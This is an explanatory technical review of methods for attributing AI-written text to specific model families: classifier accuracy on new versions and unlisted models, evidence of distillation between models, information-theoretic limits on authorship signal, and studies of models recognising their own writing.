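The classifier has high recall on Claude but low precision, meaning that many of the texts it labels as Claude's were written by other models. Each family contributed the same number of test texts. For every 100 texts by Claude, the classifier wrongly labelled about 46 texts by Gemini and GPT as Claude's. Even if it recognised all 100 of Claude's own texts, only about 68% of its "Claude" labels would be correct. When the subjects were also new, that figure was at most 57%.

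Release dates may partly explain this drift. Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest of the five training models, and the others dated from 2024 and 2025. If models from different laboratories come to write more alike over time, a Gemini model from 2026 could write more like a recent Claude than like its own predecessor. Ko and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The shifts hardly affected the easier task of telling machine text from human text. ATLAS and the encoder of Sun and colleagues still did this with an AUC above 0.99 when both the subjects and the model versions were new. New versions evidently keep the traits that distinguish them from people but lose some of those that distinguish one model family from another.

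#### Naming the version

Desai and colleagues found that their judges had even more trouble naming the exact version of a new model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models from 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts by the older three and for one of the 1,792 texts by the newer models. The judges usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead, and Opus 5.5 recognized the laboratory even for two models released after it.

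These judges recognized the laboratories of new models much better than ATLAS recognized families, but the tests were different. MAABench texts have 90 to 220 words, while half of the news articles in Desai and colleagues' study had more than 870 words, and the study's stories were longer still. The judges had also seen an unknown amount of text by many versions of each model.

### Models outside the candidate list

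All the classifiers in MAABench are closed-set, so they give a wrong name to every text from a family outside their training. The accuracy of such a classifier on a mixed stream of texts is at most:

overall accuracy = (1 − share of texts from unlisted models) × accuracy on listed models

If 30% of the texts come from unlisted models, a classifier with 99% accuracy on the rest will be right 0.7 × 99% = 69% of the time. If the listed models have also been through several releases, the same calculation with ATLAS's 84.3% accuracy on new versions gives 59%.

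A classifier's confidence does not reliably fall when a text is unfamiliar. Suppose an encoder gives five candidates scores of 2, −2, −2, −2 and −2. Softmax turns these into a probability of 93% for the first. If all five scores were lower by 10, because the text resembled none of the candidates, the first would still get 93%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it shows which candidate fits best but not how well it fits. ATLAS's usual scores have the same limitation, since they depend only on ratios between the families' probabilities.

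#### Rejection thresholds

The usual remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these" when its score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents more texts by unlisted models from being attributed to a listed one, but it also leaves more texts by listed models unnamed. In an invented example, 700 texts come from listed models and 300 from others. We assume that the texts the classifier rejects include the seven from listed models that it would have misattributed.

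| Threshold | Listed texts named | Unlisted texts named | Share of names that are right | Share of all decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 69% | 69% |
| Moderate | 630 | 120 | 84% | 81% |
| Strict | 490 | 30 | 94% | 76% |

The last column counts a rejected text as a correct decision if its author was unlisted. The moderate threshold gets the most decisions right. The strict threshold makes the names more reliable but leaves 210 texts by known models unnamed. It is better for accusing a person or a company on the basis of one text, while the moderate threshold might be better for estimating how much each model is used.

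Choosing a threshold requires texts from unlisted models, but the most important of these models don't exist yet. Researchers can simulate an unlisted model by leaving a known one out of training, as Shetty and colleagues did. How well the threshold works then depends on how closely future models resemble the ones left out.

Ko and colleagues' results show how badly this assumption can fail. For a study of distilled models, they trained ATLAS on three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and gave it a way to reject a text. They measured how much each family's components improve on the original, unadapted Qwen model:

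gain for family k = average ln P(token | family k) − average ln P(token | unadapted model)

ATLAS rejects a text if the gain is negative for all three families, meaning that none of them fits the text better than the unadapted model does. This is an absolute standard, which softmax lacks. ATLAS rejected 68.2% of the texts by Falcon3 7B and 74.6% of those by Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported connection to the three families. It wrongly attributed the rest to one of those families.

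The rule looked serviceable on Falcon and Granite, but it rejected no more than 1.5% of the texts by any of twelve recent models from outside the three families. It rejected 0.2% of the texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and assigned 92.2% of them to GPT. Most of what a current assistant writes is apparently closer to GPT, Claude or Gemini than to the unadapted Qwen model, which has had no training as an assistant.

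#### Judges without a list

A judge with no candidate list can in principle name any model, including those a fixed list would leave out, but the judges tested by Desai and colleagues favoured a few famous laboratories. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% of the 2,542 English texts. Fable 5.2, the strongest judge, identified 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but only 35.1% of those from the other eight laboratories.

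Fable 5.2 attributed some texts from the eight smaller sources to well-known developers, which lowered its precision for those developers. It was right in 50.6% of the 587 cases in which it named Anthropic and 38.7% of the 776 in which it named OpenAI. It named the eight smaller sources less readily, but when it did, it was right 79.0% of the time.

These precision figures depend on how many texts each laboratory contributed. The eight laboratories supplied 62% of the English texts, probably much more than their share of the texts most people encounter. If they had supplied a tenth as many, with the same pattern of errors, about 91% of Fable 5.2's "Anthropic" answers would have been right. An investigator therefore needs some idea of which models are in use before deciding how far to trust a label.

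### Students that write like their teachers

Classifiers are especially likely to mistake some unseen models for a particular other model, because their developers trained them on that model's answers. In Sun and colleagues' tuning experiments, the answers used for tuning affected a model's style more than the choice of starting model did.

When Ko and colleagues traced six distilled models to their stated teachers, they used the three-family version of ATLAS. Comparing the gains directly would be unfair, because one family's components may raise the probability of almost any assistant's text. The researchers therefore compared each gain with its usual value on 3,994 reference texts by Mistral and Llama models:

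z for family k = (gain for family k − average gain on reference texts) / standard deviation on reference texts

Suppose a text has a gain of 0.30 for GPT and 0.28 for Claude. If the reference texts average 0.25 for GPT, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then z is 1 for GPT. If they average 0.12 for Claude, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then z is 4 for Claude. ATLAS assigns the text to Claude, although its gain was slightly lower, because Claude's components rarely help that much with unrelated models. (These figures are invented.)

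For all six students, the true teacher received the largest share of the texts:

| Teacher | Student's original model | To Claude | To Gemini | To GPT | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Qwen3 8B | 5.3% | 1.1% | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 0.8% | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude | Qwen3.5 27B | 92.9% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Claude | Qwen3.5 4B | 76.4% | 0.6% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
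| Gemini | Qwen3 30B | 10.6% | 76.0% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | Qwen3 8B | 6.1% | 63.3% | 30.6% | 1.5% |

(The rejected texts also count in the three shares, which add up to 100%.)

The clearest comparison is between the two students built on Qwen3 8B. They had different teachers, and ATLAS classified them differently. It classified the two students with GPT teachers the same way, even though they were built on different models. ATLAS was therefore responding to something the students had acquired from their teachers.

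The test was fairly easy, because in at least four of the six cases the teacher was the same version that ATLAS's components were trained on. ATLAS is much less accurate on newer versions, so a student of a newer teacher would probably be harder to trace. ATLAS also had only three teachers to choose from, so it would have attributed a student of any other model to whichever of the three the student most resembled.

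Ko and colleagues then applied the method to models whose training is not public. ATLAS assigned 93.8% of MiniMax M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's to GPT. The researchers describe this as resemblance and do not claim that distillation took place. A model can also come to resemble Claude in other ways, such as by training on web pages that contain Claude's answers.

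### Distillation or a familiar guess

The judges in Desai and colleagues' study made similar assignments. The three strongest (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) assigned at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They assigned most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

Public allegations of distillation also suggest this. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude, and later also named Zhipu and Alibaba. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the US government has said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its reports are not neutral evidence, but Musk's testimony was about his own company.

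But a judge could produce the same pattern without distillation. If it has never read anything by Kimi K3, it cannot recognize the model and may name a famous laboratory instead. The release dates support this reading. Fable 5.2, whose knowledge ends in June 2026, named Moonshot for 93.3% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, released in January, and 77.3% of those by Kimi K2.6, released in April, but for none by Kimi K3, released in July. Similarly, it named Alibaba for 89.3% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B, released in April, but only 1.3% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, released in August.

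Lack of familiarity explains why a judge fails to name Moonshot, but it does not by itself explain why the judge says Claude for one new model and GPT for another. To find out why, Desai and colleagues split the judges' explanations into single observations, such as a remark about dry wit, and grouped similar ones. A kind of observation counted as a trait of a laboratory if it was at least twice as common among observations pointing to that laboratory as among those pointing to others. The researchers then checked which texts showed which traits.

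When the judges assigned an open model's text to Claude, their explanations usually mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. Desai and colleagues conclude that in these cases the judge had fallen back on a name it knew. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three judges noted that these models' texts had the same dry wit as Claude's. Opus 5.5 also pointed to endings that return to the opening or use a quotation, and Argon pointed to spaced dashes and parenthetical asides.

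A judge that has already decided a text is by Claude may look for Claude's traits to justify that answer, in which case the traits would not be independent evidence. Texts by an older Kimi model, Kimi K2, provide a partial check. Opus 5.5 and Argon assigned 88% and 93% of them to Claude, nearly the same shares as for Kimi K3's texts, but noted far fewer of Claude's traits in them. The verdict alone therefore did not determine which traits the judges noted.

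Desai and colleagues also ran a stylometric analysis, which measures properties of the texts without asking a language model who wrote them, so the result cannot be biased towards laboratories that a judge has read more about. The analysis showed the same shifts in style as the judges' answers, and the shifts remained after the researchers removed the dense, information-heavy style that recent models from many laboratories share. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come only from the judges' ignorance, and Kimi K3 is unlikely to resemble Claude merely because all new models are becoming alike.

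ATLAS provides a further check because its training data contained equal numbers of texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the data did not bias it toward the most familiar laboratory. Its results matched the judges' finding that Grok 4.7 resembles GPT. The share of texts it assigned to Claude rose from 63.6% for GLM-5.1 to 84.7% for GLM-5.2, consistent with the judges' verdict on GLM-5.3. It also placed MiniMax M3 closer to GPT than to Claude, though only by 56.4% to 43.6%.

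The better explanation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is that they really do write like Claude, most likely because of distillation. The evidence does not show how they acquired Claude's style or whether anyone broke a rule. For most other open models that the judges mistook for Claude, the better explanation is that the judges guessed a familiar name.

A student model can resemble its teacher and still be distinguishable from it. ATLAS assigned 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude when the only choices were Claude, GPT and Gemini, while Fable 5.2, which could name any laboratory, recognized 77.3% of that model's texts as Moonshot's. In Modarres and colleagues' tests, classifiers could also tell students from their teachers when both were among the choices. An investigator who suspects a student model should therefore collect texts from it and add it to the candidates. Until then, a text labeled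 "Claude" may come from Claude or from a model that learned to write like it.

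## Estimating how much authorship signal the text contains

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on both the texts and the classifier. Accuracy falls when a classifier is tested on new model versions, for example, but the texts need not contain less evidence of who wrote them, because a classifier trained on those versions might recover the lost accuracy. Statisticians describe the texts alone by the best achievable accuracy, which an ideal classifier would reach by using the exact probability of every text under each candidate model. Nobody can build this classifier for commercial assistants, but researchers can calculate limits on its accuracy.

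### Why a classifier's accuracy is a lower bound

Even a strong trained classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best accuracy achievable on the same texts, because the ideal classifier does at least as well as any other. The texts therefore contain at least that much authorship signal, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't limit how well another reader could do.

Sun and colleagues' results on four base models show that one classifier's result can understate how much authorship signal the texts contain. With a BERT encoder, the classifier reached 66.0%, but with an LLM2vec encoder it reached 87.3% on the same models. Treating the BERT result as the ceiling would have led to the wrong conclusion that a third of the texts could not be identified.

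Texts may contain authorship signal even when a classifier identifies their authors with only chance-level accuracy, because a better classifier might succeed. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), which uses classifiers to compare real with synthetic data, treats the two as similar only if no classifier separates them well.

The lower bound applies to a classifier's true accuracy, which a test only estimates. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) describes how to turn a classifier's scores on a limited sample into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. In a simple version, if a classifier scores 87.3% on 4,000 test texts, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 86.4%. This assumes that the researchers did not use the test texts to train or choose the classifier.

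### The best achievable accuracy for two models

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from model P or model Q. A classifier assigns some set A of possible texts to P and all the others to Q. It is right when P writes a text in A or Q writes one outside it:

accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

Here P(A) is the probability that a text by P falls in A. To make the accuracy as high as possible, we put into A every text that P is more likely to write than Q is, and leave out the rest. The value of P(A) − Q(A) for this set is the total variation distance between the models, TV(P, Q). It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never write the same text. Therefore:

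best achievable accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

The ideal classifier computes the likelihood ratio, P(text) / Q(text), and picks P if the ratio is above 1. More generally, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that among all rules that wrongly attribute a given share of Q's texts to P, a rule that compares this ratio with a threshold correctly identifies the most of P's texts. An investigator who wants to wrongly attribute fewer texts to P can therefore raise the threshold, and no other rule will identify more of P's texts at the same error rate.

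Suppose model P opens 50% of its answers with "Certainly", 30% with "Sure" and 20% with "Here", while model Q opens 20%, 30% and 50% with the same words. If both models are equally likely to have written an answer, the ideal classifier that sees only the first word assigns "Certainly" to P and "Here" to Q, and does no better than chance on "Sure". The total variation distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so no reader who sees only the first word can be right more than 65% of the time.

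Rearranging the formula turns a measured accuracy into a lower bound on the distance:

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

The right-hand side is the chance-corrected accuracy for two candidates. Sun and colleagues reported 97.8% accuracy for the tuned Llama and Qwen models, which gives a distance of at least 0.96. They reported 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, which gives a distance of at least 0.26.

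With several candidate models, the ideal classifier picks the one under which the text is most probable. *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) derives limits on this classifier's error for any number of classes, using the total variation distances between them.

### How evidence grows with length

The total variation distance between two models' texts grows as the texts get longer. We can estimate how fast from the log-likelihood ratio, ln [P(text) / Q(text)], which is a sum of one term per token. Let d be the average term, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), when P is the author. If d is 0.02, a typical token multiplies the odds in favor of P by about 1.02.

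After n tokens, the average total is nd. If the totals are normally distributed, their variance must be 2nd, as van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) show in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*. By definition, a log-likelihood ratio of x must be eˣ times as common among P's texts as among Q's. Two normal curves can satisfy this for every x only if their means are opposite and their variances are both twice the size of the mean. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, trace the result back to the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and show that the mean equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

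The ideal classifier makes a mistake when the total falls on the wrong side of zero, so:

best achievable accuracy ≈ Φ(nd / √(2nd)) = Φ(√(nd/2))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The values of d in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

| Tokens | Accuracy if d = 0.02 | Accuracy if d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | 84% | 69% |
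| 400 | 98% | 84% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Only the product of n and d matters, so if each token carries a quarter as much evidence, the text must be four times as long. Evidence from several texts known to share an author adds up in the same way if the texts are independent.

We can run the formula backwards to compare pairs of models. An accuracy of 97.8%, as for Llama and Qwen, corresponds to about 8.1 nats per answer, and 63.1%, as for the two Qwen sizes, corresponds to about 0.22 nats. Distinguishing the two Qwen sizes with 97.8% accuracy would take about 36 answers by the same author.

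These figures are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed totals and evenly spread evidence. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer caution that well-calibrated scores in real systems need not be normal, although their own speaker data came close. Evidence in text is certainly uneven, and the first token of an assistant's answer, for example, provides far more of it than later ones. Some answers also contain almost no evidence. If two models both answer a question with "Paris", no classifier can tell the answers apart.

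### From accuracy to bits

Measuring the signal as information helps when there are more than two candidates. Before anyone reads the text, the uncertainty about which of m equally likely models wrote it is log₂ m bits, or 2.32 bits for five models. The information in the text, I, is the average amount by which reading it can reduce this uncertainty.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain how an error rate limits I. A classifier's guess depends on the author only through the text, so the guess cannot contain more information about the author than the text does. This is the data processing inequality. A guess that is wrong with probability e leaves at most two kinds of uncertainty, namely whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other m − 1 models is the author. Subtracting both from the total gives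 a form of Fano's inequality:

I ≥ log₂ m − h(e) − e × log₂(m − 1)

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For the five assistants, e is 0.029, so h(e) is 0.19 bits and the last term is 0.06. The texts therefore contain at least 2.32 − 0.19 − 0.06 = 2.07 bits about their author. The same calculation for other results looks like this:

| Candidates | Classifier | Accuracy | Information, at least | Needed for certainty |
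|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five assistants | LLM2vec | 97.1% | 2.07 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Four instruction-tuned models | LLM2vec | 96.3% | 1.71 bits | 2 bits |
| Four base models | LLM2vec | 87.3% | 1.25 bits | 2 bits |
| Four base models | BERT | 66.0% | 0.54 bits | 2 bits |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | LLM2vec | 59.8% | 0.39 bits | 2 bits |
| Eight families (Modarres and colleagues) | Four types of evidence | 81.4% | 1.78 bits | 3 bits |

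The two rows for base models have the same candidates, and the better encoder more than doubles the lower bound. The bound is slightly higher for the test on eight families than for the one on four instruction-tuned models, despite the lower accuracy, because a correct choice among eight gives more information than a correct choice among four.

The pattern of errors can raise the bound further. In the earlier example with models A to E, 84% accuracy implies at least 1.37 bits. But the classifier only confused D with E, so every wrong answer still narrowed the author down to two models. Calculating the information from the full table of guesses gives 1.94 bits.

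Fano's inequality also converts an upper limit on I into an upper limit on accuracy. If a text contained at most 0.39 bits about which of the four Qwen models wrote it, no reader could be right more than 59.8% of the time. A classifier's accuracy cannot establish an upper limit on I, because it gives only a minimum.

### Testing likelihoods directly

All these estimates start from a trained classifier. ATLAS, for example, trains components to approximate the likelihood test, but researchers can apply the test directly when the candidates' own probabilities are available. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) computes the average surprisal of the text's tokens under each candidate, given the prompt, and attributes the text to the candidate with the lowest average. If the candidates are equally likely, the probabilities are exact and every candidate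 divides the text into the same tokens, this is the ideal classifier. Its accuracy would then estimate the best achievable accuracy, not just a lower bound on it.

Radvand and colleagues prove that the rates of false attributions and misses both fall exponentially with text length. The proof assumes that every token has either zero probability or at least some minimum probability, and that the candidate models differ by at least a fixed average Kullback–Leibler divergence along the text. They also show that, for some pairs of models, no test can make both rates fall faster than exponentially.

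The guarantees are very loose for texts of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula cannot guarantee an error rate below 5% for texts shorter than about 130,000 tokens, even if the candidates differ by a full nat per token, fifty times the d of 0.02 used above.

In practice the test did much better. Radvand and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia passages and had each model write 300 tokens. They then tested whether a given model, rather than the other three, had written each text. The rate of false attributions never exceeded 2%. The test missed at most 4% of a model's texts, except for Llama 3, for which it missed 14% of the news articles and 10% of the Wikipedia passages.

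The researchers attribute these misses to the similarity between Llama 3 and Llama 2, but that is probably only part of the explanation. On the news articles, the test missed no texts by the other three models, so every false attribution must have been of a Llama 3 text. The test falsely attributed texts to Falcon at a rate of 2%, the same as for Llama 2, so it evidently attributed some of Llama 3's texts to an unrelated model.

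Vocabulary size may also matter, because a model with a smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, which lowers its average surprisal per token. Llama 2 and Falcon have smaller vocabularies than Llama 3, so they would have an advantage if the experiments averaged over each model's own tokens. The theory avoids this by assuming a common tokenization for each comparison.

A variant of the test checks whether one particular model wrote a text, without a list of alternatives. It compares the text's average surprisal under the model with the average expected if the model had written it, and accepts the model as the author if the two are close. This can miss obvious signal. Suppose a model always chooses between two words with equal probability, while another author always uses the first. Every token by either has a surprisal of ln 2 under the model, so the test accepts both, although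 a likelihood-ratio test could tell them apart from a few tokens. Radvand and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a minimum gap in surprisal.

#### Judging a set of samples

If one text contains too little evidence, an investigator can pool many. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, present Anubis, a program that judges whether most of a set of code samples came from a particular model or only a few did. It works as follows:

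1. Anubis draws an equal number of fresh samples from the suspected model.
2. It computes the probability of every sample under that model and sorts the samples into buckets. Each bucket covers probabilities within a factor of two.
3. It compares the share of samples in each bucket between the two sets.
4. It then checks within each bucket whether particular programs occur more often in one set than in the other.

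The last step works because models often write the same short program more than once. Anubis needs the model's probabilities. These are hard to compute because different token sequences can produce the same text, so Anubis adds up the probabilities of several such sequences.

Canonne and colleagues used 2,000 samples for each of 164 Python problems. They mixed samples from the suspected models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, with samples from a third model, Stable Code, in varying proportions. The AUC stayed above 0.9 when the thresholds for "few" and "most" were at least 70 percentage points apart, for example 20% and 90%, and was lower when they were closer. The results don't include the error rate at any one threshold, and they cover only small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The theoretical guarantee requires far more samples, because the number needed grows with the number of possible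 outputs.

### What the estimate depends on

The amount of authorship signal depends on the prompts, what the reader can see, the length of the text and which models are candidates.

The amount of authorship signal depends on the prompt, because some prompts leave models little room to differ, as in the example where both answer "Paris". The low accuracy of Modarres and colleagues' classifier on rewritten passages is only weak evidence for this, since it is another lower bound on the signal.

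An ideal classifier does at least as well when it sees the prompt, because it can always ignore it. Suppose one model answers "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2, while another does the reverse. A reader can always identify the author from the answer if they know the question, but can only guess if they don't. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) tested detectors that use a model's probabilities to separate machine text from human text, and found that knowing the prompt raised the AUC of every detector by at least 0.1.

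The effect of length varies with the kind of text. Radvand and colleagues also used their test to separate models' texts from human ones, with a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the human texts. Its performance on news and stories usually settled after 20 to 30 tokens, but on Wikipedia passages it took 50 to 100. They suggest that factual subjects lead people and models to write more alike.

Accuracy depends on the candidate set because each added model gives a classifier another way to be wrong. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy on pairs of assistants ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with 97.1% for all five assistants. An estimate of 2.07 bits therefore applies to these five models' answers to UltraChat prompts, classified without the prompts and up to 512 tokens long.

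### Signal that exists and signal a reader can use

A text can contain a strong signal that a particular reader cannot use, because real readers lack the ideal classifier's unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the candidates. A watermark is the clearest case, since it can be unmistakable to someone who has its word lists and look like chance to anyone else.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes the reader into account. They fix a family V of possible readers, such as all logistic regressions on word counts, and measure how much the text improves the best prediction in that family:

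usable information = lowest average loss without the text − lowest average loss with it

The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the reader assigns to the true author. With five equally likely models, the lowest average loss without the text is 2.32 bits. If the best reader in V always assigns the true author a probability of 90%, its loss with the text is 0.15 bits, so the text contains 2.17 bits that V can use. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals I. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) applies the same distinction to images, where a less than ideal decision maker may be unable to use all the information an image contains.

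Processing a text cannot add information about its author, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase the usable information. Decoding a watermark gives usable information to a reader who could not have decoded it alone. A fine-tuned encoder also increases it by turning an answer into numbers that a single layer of weights can sort by author.

Sun and colleagues' trained encoder can therefore use the 2.07 bits, but a reader with different training might be able to use much less of the signal, or more.

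## Comparing classifiers with models' recognition of their own text

A language model asked whether it wrote a text is acting as a classifier with different training. Researchers can estimate how much of the text's identifying information the model uses by comparing its score with a dedicated classifier's. The comparison is fair only if both read the same texts, choose among the same candidate models and have the same chance level, and if the researchers record which of them saw labelled examples.

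### What goes wrong when the conditions differ

Comparing numbers from separate studies often breaks all four conditions. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and the models were right about 10% of the time. The 87-point difference is a poor measure of what the models failed to notice. The classifier chose among five candidates and the models among ten, including both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The texts answered different prompts, and the classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled answers per candidate, while the models were given none.

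The classifier and the model must be tested on the same texts because length and editing change the amount of signal. On paraphrased and stripped answers, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right more than twice as often with the full text as with 50 words. A model that read only a 50-word extract would therefore look worse than a classifier that read the full text, even if the two were equally good.

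Models can also use cues in the prompt to identify who wrote a text. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether models can tell who wrote Python code. An early version of one prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99% by matching the order. Once the researchers randomized the order of the names, no model scored above 82%.

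Changing the candidates can reverse a result. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed Claude Haiku 4.5 one of its own solutions beside one by DeepSeek-V3, it picked its own 83.9% of the time, but only 31.5% of the time when the other solution was by GPT-5. Either figure alone would misrepresent how well Claude Haiku 4.5 recognizes its own code.

Chance levels differ with the share of texts that are the model's own. In Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test, each model saw 1,000 texts, of which it had written 100, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. In Barkhordar and Thapa's version, a third of the solutions were the model's own, and the same strategy would score 66.7%. Balanced accuracy removes this difference:

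balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" answers on own texts + share of "no" answers on others' texts)

A model that cannot tell the texts apart scores 50% on this measure, however often it answers "yes".

Two tests can differ in difficulty even when both have a chance level of 50%. Suppose a reader scores each text by how much it resembles the reader's own writing. The scores for its own texts and for other texts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are δ standard deviations apart. If the reader sees one text at a time, its best cutoff is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is Φ(δ/2). If it sees one text of each kind and picks the one with the higher score, its accuracy is Φ(δ/√2). With δ = 1, the same reader is right about 69% of single texts and 76% of pairs. A classifier should therefore take the same kind of test as the model it is compared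 with. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier chose between the same two solutions that the models saw.

Whether the model is given labelled examples matters as much as any of these. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Juergen Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models had written an analysis of a political statement. Claude was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled analyses in the prompt. A comparison that doesn't report whether the model had examples could therefore make it look mediocre or nearly perfect.

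### Results near chance

The dispute over self-recognition dates from 2024. As Barkhordar and Thapa summarize, Panickssery and colleagues tested models on summaries and found that GPT-4 recognized its own 73.5% of the time without training. They also found that as fine-tuning made models better at recognizing their own summaries, the models rated those summaries more favourably. Davidson and colleagues tested ten models and found no consistent self-recognition. Models that seemed to succeed were picking the answer they judged best.

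Bai and colleagues tested self-recognition in ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts.

On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, and most models scored below the 90% that always answering "no" would earn. A model can score below 90% and still recognize its own text. For example, a model that answers "yes" to 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others clearly recognizes its writing, but its accuracy is only 80%. F1 is more informative here. That model would have an F1 of 0.44, while all ten real models were below 0.30.

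The lower accuracy on long texts may not mean recognition got worse. A model that answers "yes" at a fixed rate r regardless of the author has an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8r. An r of 10% gives 82%, and an r of 22% gives 72%. The models could have produced both averages by guessing, if they claimed more of the long texts as their own.

When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although these models had written only 40%. Only five of the ten named themselves as the author of any short text, and only four did so for any long one. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text, so it was right only about its own.

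These results show that the models failed but not why, because no trained classifier was tested on the same texts. Barkhordar and Thapa included one in their study of code, a logistic regression on sequences of two to five characters, and tested it on problems absent from its training data. The code came from five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which all attempted problems from three public collections.

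When the models judged one solution at a time, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Only two of these results differed reliably from chance after correction for the number of tests.

Accuracy varied more in the pairwise results, from 29% to 84%, but code length explained most of the variation. Models scored 79% to 84% when their code was the longer of the two in 89% to 97% of pairs, and 29% to 41% when it was longer in only 2% to 11%. Across the 14 combinations of models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of pairs in which a model's own code was longer was 0.93. Most models apparently picked the longer and better documented solution as their own. GPT-5 seemed to rely on documentation more than length. It picked its own code over Grok's 81.9% of the time, but always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of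 the time.

The researchers then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the code and gave variables neutral names. The programs still passed their tests as often as before. In ten of twelve repeated tests, the models' accuracy was now between 44% and 58%, which did not differ reliably from chance. The other two results reflected a difference in length that the cleaning had not removed. On cleaned pairs that included GPT-5, the trained classifier was right 93% to 96% of the time and the models at most 58%, so the code still contained a strong signal that the models did not use.

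This is the clearest measurement of the gap, but it covers only short Python functions. The five models were GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 (an older open model), and three small or fast model versions.

### Stronger results in 2026

Dietrich's study comes closest to a fair comparison on prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large were given the same instructions and each analysed 55 political statements five times. Claude and Llama 3.3 70B then tried to name the author of each analysis, with and without labelled examples. Dietrich also fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model with 220 million parameters, and tested it on statements absent from its training data.

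| Reader | Labelled examples | Possible answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 4 | About 20% to 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 4 | 38.7% or 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4 | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 99.6% |
| T5-base | About 1,000 | 5 | 0.991 (macro-F1) |

(The paper gives two figures for Llama in each condition.)

With four possible answers, guessing would be right 25% of the time, not the 20% the paper uses. Llama given no examples therefore did no better than guessing, while Claude's chance-corrected score was 0.61. T5 also had a macro-F1 of 0.978 on 24 new statements.

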